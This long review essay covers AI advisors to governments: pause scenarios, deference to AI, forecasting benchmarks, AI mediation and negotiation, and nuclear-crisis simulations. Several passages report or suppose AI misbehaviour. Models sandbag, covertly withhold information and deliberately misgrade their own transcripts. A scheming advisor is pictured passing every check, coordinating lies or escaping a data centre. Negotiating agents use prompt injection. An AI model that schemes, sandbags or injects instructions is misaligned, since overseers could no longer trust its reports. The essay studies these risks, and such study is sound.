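Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this would work. In comments quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of the scenario, he says that people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He suspects the correct answer is that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Even if the pause gave researchers time to reach that answer, governments could still reject it. Still, Soares thinks Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he prefers.

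By 2040, governments are very certain that their AIs are aligned, and give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Leaders can overrule any AI until this handover, but afterwards the AIs have the final say on the matters handed over to them, instead of only advising. Presidents still run everyday policy, but if one tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

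Alexander would then let the AIs decide how long to wait before building superintelligence. If they said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them that long. The plan relies most on AI judgement after the danger of trusting a misaligned system is supposed to have passed.

### Compared with the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, reliance on AI comes before the agreement. OpenBrain appears to solve alignment within months, and AIs then write the treaty. In *AI 2040*, people make the deal about a decade before superintelligence exists.

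Kokotajlo is now scornful of a timetable like OpenBrain's. When Rodriguez asked him why companies couldn't keep fixing problems as they appeared, he replied, "You think you can do all this in three months?" A misaligned AI may hide its faults until it is too late to correct them. Researchers may have to stop several times and retrain models with a different design. A safer design may also be slower. In his example, an AI that reasons in a form people can't read is five times as efficient as one that writes out its thoughts. A company in a race would find it hard to choose the readable model. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short with only human researchers.

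The early deal also avoids the problem China had with DeepCent-2, which already controlled security at the site where China tested it. Under Plan A, foreign auditors are inside the data centres years before any AI is that capable.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* likens the slowdown ending, which its authors did not recommend, to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do recommend Plan A, but they put the chance that governments will do something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Together, these figures give a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

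### Greenblatt on deferring to AI

If governments don't slow the race, people may have to hand work and decisions over to AI quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040* and is chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, considers how they could do this less dangerously in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* He defines deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. An AI advisor might give a president three options for responding to a rival's new model, whereas an AI to which people had deferred would choose one and carry it out.

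Deference can be partial. People might let AI run alignment experiments while they make the strategic choices, until a later model is good enough at strategy too. With full deference, they trust AI with everything and have no reliable way to stop it if it turns out to be seeking power for itself.

Greenblatt would defer to AIs on safety research and strategy once they are slightly more capable than the work requires, and no more capable than that. He thinks this would probably mean AIs no more intelligent than top human experts, though they might run more than 30 times faster. Such systems are easier for people to oversee than superintelligent ones and less likely to be scheming. A much more capable AI might do the work better, but it would be harder to tell whether it was really trying to do it well.

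He sets several conditions for deference to go well:

- The AIs must not be scheming. Greenblatt considers this a large part of the difficulty, but mostly assumes in this essay that developers have dealt with it separately.
- They must be aligned enough to pursue people's interests faithfully on huge, open-ended tasks, including when nobody can check the result. They must also accept correction from a group of people or a human institution.
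- They must be competent at messy conceptual work, at anticipating safety problems, and at making strategic decisions when feedback is poor or absent.

The last two conditions are hard to test. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check in the same way whether a new training method will keep a much more intelligent successor honest. The abilities Greenblatt says the AIs need include wisdom, by which he largely means reasoning well about questions that events don't quickly settle.

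The first AIs don't need to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes that if they are good enough, they will make their successors more aligned and wiser, and those will improve the next generation. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". It would ease the earlier worry about a long chain of models that each check the next. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance of succeeding ten times in a row is about 81 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if the chance of failure stays at 10 per cent. Most of the danger would lie in the first few steps, which is a strong reason to take those slowly. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he isn't sure how hard it would be to reach.

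The AIs would also need time. Suppose it would take two months of capabilities work alone to build a system that could handle threats from rival projects. If every hour of that work required another hour to keep the new systems aligned and wise, the job would take four months. A company would then need a two-month lead over a rival that skipped the safety work. If it had less, its AIs would have to gain time by coordinating with foreign rivals, sabotaging them or pressing for new policies. The AIs might then be handling the diplomacy that people handle in *AI 2040*.

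Greenblatt estimates that, after a good start, the AIs would have perhaps a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. That figure excludes the chance of a bad start, which may be the larger danger. He says that deferring to AIs in a rush would be hugely risky and that having more time would be far better, but he thinks rushed deference is probably the best available strategy if nobody can secure that time. His essay therefore describes what to do if governments fail to slow the race. He also considers Plan A unlikely, but thinks it is worth pushing for.

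### Handing over moral decisions too

Greenblatt wants people to keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AI to decide most of those questions as well. The essay, written while the blogger was a visiting scholar at Forethought, is a personal guest post and does not state Forethought's position.

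Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, since developers can aim for good character while evolution did not. They could also be far more intelligent, and some decisions in an intelligence explosion may have to be made too quickly for any person. An advisor that must wait for a minister's approval would be too slow for those decisions.

Another argument is that many people probably wouldn't follow an AI's moral advice. Suppose an AI correctly concludes that governments should use the resources of space in a way most voters find strange. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people would often not believe it, and that many who did wouldn't act on it. On this view, advice is not enough to prevent serious moral mistakes, so AI needs the power to decide.

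But the same people who had ignored the advice would have to agree to hand over that power. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the change could come gradually. Governments might give political rights to digital minds, which could eventually outnumber human voters. Factions that disagreed about morality might also let AI settle the matter, each expecting to be proved right. Such a bargain could work while nobody knew the answer, but a faction that found it had lost would have a strong reason to back out.

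The essay says people should hand over most critical decisions to AIs only when there is good evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are skilled at philosophy, have fairly stable preferences and will change their values for good reasons. The AIs should also be immensely more intelligent than people and have done well at less important decisions, such as running a company. As a stage on the way to AI rule, leaders would for a time make major decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

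Greenblatt wants deference to AI to begin before it becomes much more intelligent than people, while Bentham's Bulldog would wait until long after. Greenblatt needs AI to manage an emergency while remaining open to human correction, so he looks for the least capable system that can do the job. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to make better moral decisions than people ever could, and is mainly concerned with whether the handover should happen rather than when.

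An AI that may later change its values is harder to test, because even if researchers established what it wants today, they would also have to know whether it would still deserve trust after years of reflection. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to electing representatives. Voters can remove a representative, but a country that had given AIs control of its legal system might have no way to regain that control.

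### Whether the plan presumes wise leaders

Leaders wise enough to adopt Plan A might hardly need AI advisors. Alexander admits that America is wise in the scenario "by narrative fiat", while other countries act according to their interests. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the story assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's outlook by 2028. In the commenter's view, most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and a president facing angry voters might simply take over the AI companies.

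Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, made a related criticism. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he found it hard to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

Kokotajlo does not claim that leaders will probably be wise. He told Axios, in a remark the review quotes, that it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington understand what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed things. A president who panics in 2029 would do better with a detailed plan than without one. In his war games, which partly support this, presidents often reversed course after a shock such as an AI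 escaping from a data centre, but usually too late.

This is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but it does not make wise leadership more likely. The plan does require less of leaders at the start than it might seem to. A president doesn't need to know how to align a superintelligence to fear losing control of one, or to see that China will want to inspect American data centres. The first agreement could also be crude. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *total research transparency would be nice* describes governments starting with a hurried stopgap and gradually turning it into a mature system.

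Keeping the deal may be harder than making it. Two more presidential terms begin before 2040, in 2033 and 2037. If each incoming administration had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the deal, the deal would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving both. In about two of the war games, governments limited computing power without making research public, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then abandoned the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Trusted AI advisors could help prevent this by showing voters the risks of ending the deal. But advisors that arrived in the mid-2030s would be too late for the original decision, and perhaps for the new president in 2033.

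By late July, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the first step and thought the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it. He argued that Chinese AI progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. On 5 August, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. One rule he has suggested would make companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development. Congress could pass it without a treaty or a trustworthy AI advisor, though American leaders would have to accept the risk that China would catch up before agreeing to limits of its own.

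## How well AI now forecasts, mediates and negotiates

Nobody has built the advisors in these scenarios, but researchers have started to test weaker systems on the same tasks. By autumn 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. There is much less evidence about mediation and negotiation, and most of it comes from low-stakes exercises. In simulated nuclear crises, models often gave different recommendations when researchers repeated a question.

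### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 per cent forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

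Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90 per cent to sound decisive, she can expect 0.25.

The score also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart, which good calibration doesn't require. Suppose a fifth of border disputes turn violent. A forecaster who gives every dispute a 20 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but can't tell a minister which disputes to worry about. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who gives 80 per cent to a fifth of the disputes and 5 per cent to the rest scores 0.07.

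### Catching up with the superforecasters

A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predict events 300 days ahead about as reliably as regular forecasters do 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. An earlier report from the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, 0.101. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72 per cent would score 0.081, and one who always gave it about 68 per cent would score 0.101. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

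In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The benchmark has two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often need judgement about one-off events. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

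"Parity" here means that the test did not detect a difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41 per cent of the time. For Google DeepMind's entry, the figure was 14 per cent. Both results are consistent with equal skill or with a small human lead.

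The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute plans to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

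Market questions have another weakness, because entrants receive the current market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) reports that, by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price and would have done better by copying it. None had clearly beaten the price after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. (Without the correction, if all 527 were no better than the price, about 26 would still pass an ordinary 5 per cent test by luck.) Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to clearly beating it. A government would have no market price to use for a question such as whether a rival is hiding a data centre.

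### The Metaculus Cup

In a separate comparison, Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted parity in about six months, though a few top forecasters said they were no longer confident of beating AI.

On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

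Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens cup results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies. Luck can greatly affect the results of a single cup. If two equally good forecasters' Brier scores typically differ by 0.1 on each question, their average scores will typically differ by about 0.014 after fifty independent questions. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was only 0.02. Three AI systems finishing in the top five is harder to attribute to luck than a single AI winner would be, and the result agrees with ForecastBench.

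Telling the Future attributes the systems' success mainly to speed. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take the writer a week. For one cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. According to the Hindustan Times, developers also combine models from different companies and have them debate the answer. They can test a change by giving the system only old data and asking it to forecast events that have since happened.

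Shulman wants to test advisors on history in this way, but later information can leak into the test. For example, a search for articles about an election may return a page updated after the vote. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions whose outcomes were already known. The system's developers found that leakage affected only 1.65 per cent of search results, but the difference in scores is small enough that leakage might explain it.

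These results support Shulman's view. In *AI 2040*, AI superforecasters help governments in the mid-2030s, but real systems have reached roughly that level on ordinary questions about a decade earlier. They did so with little charitable help, as Forethought's argument about paying customers would suggest. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Mantic, another forecasting start-up, has also worked for the British government. Good AI forecasting may therefore be arriving before governments can enforce a halt, which would be the wrong order.

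### Helping people find common ground

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known experiments on AI mediation. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people can reach agreement through open discussion. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote a private opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then wrote criticisms, which the system used to revise the statement.

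The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups often moved closer to a shared view. The most successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. The researchers replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the makeup of the British population.

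This supports the modest part of Forethought's programme, in which an AI facilitator helps a group discover what it already agrees on. Diplomacy is harder because a delegation at a treaty conference hides how much it would concede, as in Fearon's bargaining problem, and its government has to abide by the text. The participants here had little to gain by lying about their opinions, and nobody had to carry out the statement they endorsed. The 56 per cent majority is also narrow, and in many cases people preferred the human's statement.

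### A tournament of negotiating agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues tested AI systems that bargain on someone's behalf. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in performance came largely from the instructions. The agents competed in a round-robin tournament of about 120,000 negotiations.

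In one exercise, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a chair, so every dollar the buyer saved was a dollar the seller lost. In the others, a landlord bargained with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate over several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cared most about the moving date could get the date they wanted by accepting the longer lease that mattered most to the landlord.

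Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and an effort to understand the other side. Warm agents reached deals more often, and in negotiations over several issues they earned more points and created more total value for the two sides. They did well mainly by avoiding breakdowns. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less than others and dominant agents claimed more.

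A tendency to avoid breakdowns in negotiations is valuable to two governments that would both lose from a war, but it would be less valuable to a government whose delegate kept accepting poor terms. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

Some agents in the competition also used prompt injection, a danger that human diplomats don't face. These agents put text into their messages that the other side's model might treat as an instruction. Vaccaro and colleagues list the tactic's effectiveness among the results that theories of human negotiation don't explain. If a foreign delegation could use it to learn the worst terms a government would accept, the government would be safer with a human negotiator, even a less skilful one.

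The researchers also tested the agents against people. At the time of the paper, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with points and prizes at stake, and the team was still collecting data. Businesses already use negotiating software for real money. In 2022, Walmart adopted a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled individually. But a supplier can take a bad contract to court, and Walmart can find another supplier.

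### Playing leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted each other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

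The table shows how often each model reached different levels of escalation in its games:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

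The simulation's design explains some of this. Random accidents could replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one but never a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, points out that nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of triggering an accident, and that 46 accidents occurred in the 21 games. Accidents caused both of the full nuclear wars listed for GPT-5.2. Gemini was the only model that chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

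The models were also playing to win. Some prompts told them that an opportunity might not come again, and one of the fictional leaders had a reputation for unpredictability. A model that plays such a leader well may choose actions it would advise a real president against. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial. War on the Rocks says the study is more careful about its caveats than most headlines about it, and notes that commentators drew sweeping and opposite lessons from it.

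The effect of deadlines matters more for AI advisors than the number of simulated nuclear strikes, because leaders in an intelligence explosion would be consulting their advisors under deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, largely because it kept showing restraint while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have concluded that it was extremely cautious.

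The games also show how a good forecaster can fail when conditions change. In one, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, and Gemini used that record to predict a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear attack. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still predicted only a nuclear threat.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests a more limited use for AI, in which it helps leaders explore where escalation tends to get out of control. Leaders would need to trust the AI less for this than for a recommendation, but they would still need some reason to think that real opponents behave like the simulated ones.

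### Asking for the same advice five times

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven older models directly for advice on 400 scenarios, putting different countries in the same roles. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others. The models often gave the United States and Britain more aggressive advice than they gave China and Russia.

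A team from the same two organisations, the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, then tested AI models on nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Each model answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses in total. In crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

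The five answers to a crisis question were identical only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. A lower setting would probably make the answers more consistent, but it could also hide how close the choice was. It would be more useful to run the system many times and show the president how the answers divided.

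The advice also depended on which country was making the decision. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good advisor should take them into account. Wording had a smaller effect, with sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increasing the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

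In the study's crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of advice. This casts some doubt on Goldhaber's hope that advisors will reason in ways that people can trust across borders. But when the question was whether a country should start a nuclear weapons programme, nearly every answer was no, and no two models differed significantly. The study collected decisions instead of probabilities, so it can't show whether the advice differed because the models predicted different outcomes or because they accepted different risks.

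The fixed choices may also make the models look less cooperative than they are. GLM and Gemini rejected arms-control agreements about 70 per cent of the time when they could only accept or refuse. When researchers let the models propose something else in a small follow-up, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. Every proposal was to cooperate on certain conditions, as countries do in a treaty with inspections.

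The nuclear benchmark has no human answers for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* compared models' choices with those of 107 national security experts who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now old, and the experts' choices were not necessarily right.

### Forecasts about a government's own choices

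A leader usually needs to know what would happen under each available policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the institute think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but expect it to improve gradually.

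Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a government is considering an export ban on advanced chips. Half of all years are tense and half are calm, and governments impose bans in 80 per cent of tense years but only 20 per cent of calm ones. The chances of war are:

| | With a ban | Without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Tense year | 15% | 20% |
| Calm year | 1.5% | 2% |
| All years together | 12.3% | 5.6% |

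The ban makes war less likely whether relations are good or bad. But war is more than twice as likely in years with a ban, because governments mostly impose bans when relations are already bad. An advisor that put the chance of war at 12.3 per cent in years with a ban and 5.6 per cent in years without one would be perfectly calibrated, but a leader who took the difference as the effect of the ban would wrongly reject it.

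The remedy is to compare cases in similar circumstances. If the advisor knows that this is a tense year, it should report the figures for tense years, 15 and 20 per cent. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI could do this for many circumstances at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which an AI could work through, though at high expense, but a human team could not. The method still fails if it omits an important factor, such as a secret warning that prompted the ban.

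If the government imposes the ban, only the 15 per cent forecast can be scored, because the 20 per cent forecast was for what would happen without a ban. An advisor that had put that second figure at 60 per cent would have the same Brier score. Although the scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, it doesn't stop an advisor from exaggerating the danger of whatever it wants the leader to reject, and the advisor's record would stay excellent as long as the leader kept following its advice.

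Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are working on a test that avoids this problem. They use Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This should show whether AI systems can distinguish causes from coincidences, though a game is much simpler than the world. Governments could also learn something from decisions they can make at random, such as which version of a letter to send to late taxpayers, but they can't choose at random whether to honour a treaty.

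### Questions with little precedent

Long-range questions are harder to learn from. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that forecasters get few chances to predict, check and improve when each answer takes years to arrive. A habit that usually works for questions about next month, such as expecting slow change, may also be wrong for questions about the next decade.

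Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. It cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. For AI, people who reasoned from a general theory, such as that more computing power brings steady gains, may have done better.

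Some experts doubt that forecasters are especially bad at predicting AI progress. Advances in AI tend to cluster, as job losses do in a recession, so several bad misses may be one piece of bad luck. Forecasters could just as easily overestimate progress in the next few years.

Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing the system to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't correct the error, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out the consequences. A leader could instead ask which policy would be best if superintelligence arrived by 2030, but that is a conditional question on a subject where forecasters have been wrong for years.

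## Whether leaders could tell that the advice is honest

An AI system that forecasts as well as the best people could still give dishonest advice. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the number of chips they use to train AI. The President's AI advisor reports that China is probably cheating and recommends ending the agreement. The President can't visit the Chinese data centres and doesn't know how neural networks work. He has to decide whether to believe the advisor before he can find out whether it was right.

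### Four ways the advice could be wrong

The advisor may have made an honest error, perhaps by mistaking a steelworks for a data centre. A scored record on similar questions would show how often it makes such mistakes. Where no public record exists, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests testing AI systems on unpublished research, since they can't have memorised the answers. Governments have much similar material in their classified archives. Officials could give the advisor what analysts knew during an old arms-control dispute, then compare its conclusion with what the government learned later.

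The advisor may also be sycophantic, telling the President what he wants to hear because he has often said that he distrusts the agreement. Officials can test for this by asking the same question as if from people with different opinions, as in Forethought's flip test. If the advisor puts the chance of cheating at 75 per cent for a president who opposes the agreement and 45 per cent for one who supports it, at least one answer is wrong, and officials can see this without knowing anything about the Chinese data centres.

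The advisor may also be too persuasive. If its developer trained it to get its recommendations adopted, it might leave the President 95 per cent sure of something that the evidence makes only 60 per cent likely. It could do this without saying anything false, by leaving out whatever weakened its case. Staff who have not spoken to the advisor could check for this by studying the same evidence and writing down their own estimate. A large gap between their estimate and the President's would be a warning sign.

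Finally, the advisor may be scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its overseers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. It might want the agreement to end because the agreement limits the chips available to AI systems like itself. A capable schemer would pass all the checks above. It would answer the historical questions correctly, give both presidents the same false figure, and choose evidence that also misled the staff. Officials would need to know why it gave its answers, which is much harder to find out than whether its past answers were right.

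### What 200 good answers prove

Suppose the President starts by giving the advisor an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and a 20 per cent chance of scheming. Officials ask it 200 questions whose answers they can check, and it answers them well. An aligned advisor would do this, but so would a competent schemer, because an early lie could lose it the trust it needed for a later one. Since good answers are equally likely either way, the President's estimate should stay at 80 per cent, even after another 2,000 of them.

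The 200 answers show that the advisor is competent. Its competence is useful if it is aligned, but also gives the President a reason to rely on it more, which makes the remaining 20 per cent more dangerous.

Officials would learn more from questions on which a schemer could gain by lying. Suppose they ask five of these, and a schemer has a 30 per cent chance of lying on each. It would answer all five truthfully about 17 per cent of the time, so five truthful answers would raise the chance that the advisor is aligned from 80 to 96 per cent. But this works only if the advisor doesn't realise that officials can check the answers. If a schemer recognised nine in ten of these questions as tests, it would have only a 3 per cent chance of lying on each, and five truthful answers would raise the chance that the advisor is aligned to just 82 per cent.

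The President might also consult a second advisor that he thinks has the same 20 per cent chance of being compromised. If the two advisors' failures are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If they have the same developer or learned from the same data, whatever corrupted one may well have corrupted the other, and the chance that both are compromised may stay near 20 per cent.

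Adding more advisors does little to protect against a fault they all share. Suppose each advisor has a 20 per cent chance of being compromised, which includes a 15 per cent chance of a fault that compromises every advisor, with the rest coming from separate causes. The chance that two advisors are both compromised is then about 15.3 per cent. With three it is still about 15 per cent, whereas three fully independent advisors would all be compromised less than 1 per cent of the time. A president would therefore do better to add one advisor with a different origin than five more from the same company.

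Two compromised advisors may have different goals and so tell different lies. If they disagreed, the President would know that something was wrong, but not which advisor to believe. If they had found a way to coordinate, as the two negotiating AIs do in *AI 2027*, they could tell the same lie, and the President would get no warning.

### What tests for scheming have found

Researchers have built tests in which a model could benefit from hiding something. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describe the two organisations' joint study of "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Leading models from several companies sometimes did this without being told to.

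In one experiment, researchers asked OpenAI's model o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They told it that the company would not release the model if anyone discovered the sandbagging. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it worked out that its alignment was being tested. In rare cases, it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and deliberately gave the wrong grade.

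The researchers then trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. In more than 180 test situations that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. In a separate test on conversations that resembled ordinary use, deception fell much less, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI cautions that the two tests used different methods and says it does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. The smaller reduction is the more worrying result because an advisor's work would be closer to those conversations.

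Both organisations share Max Harms's worry about Safer-2, that a model may only have learned to hide its scheming. From outside, such a model would look the same as one that had stopped scheming. OpenAI compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks so well that he appears both honest and unusually successful.

The models' awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. o3 took more covert actions when researchers edited its reasoning to remove the thought that it was in a test, and fewer when they added that thought. After the training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5 per cent of samples, up from 2.3 per cent. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those samples, that would explain only 4.5 points of a fall of more than 12 points in its rate of covert actions. Stated awareness therefore can't explain most of the improvement, but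 a model could also recognise a test without writing that down.

Models' awareness of being tested may be growing for reasons unrelated to safety training. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model that OpenAI trained only for capability in an experimental run. The share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. Such awareness would make a president's most informative questions less reliable, since those are the ones on which a scheming AI has a reason to lie.

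The researchers also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. It then became more likely to act covertly, even when this did not serve the goal. Training against scheming mostly suppressed the hidden goal, but testers who searched harder still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue it. This was probably an easy case, since the researchers did not make the model resist the training. Further training on other skills, such as coding, raised the rate of covert actions from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, and the model began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. A government would therefore need to repeat its tests after every update to its advisor.

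Apollo Research did not think the models of 2025 were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming. The models often misjudged what a test was for, and Apollo found no sign that they were pursuing long-term goals of their own. But models have become much more capable in the year since.

### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

The 2025 study relied heavily on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. In the example, an official who read that the advisor wanted more chips for itself would know not to trust its report. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. A developer can easily make the monitoring unreliable by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good, which is why OpenBrain avoids this with Safer-1 in *AI 2027*.

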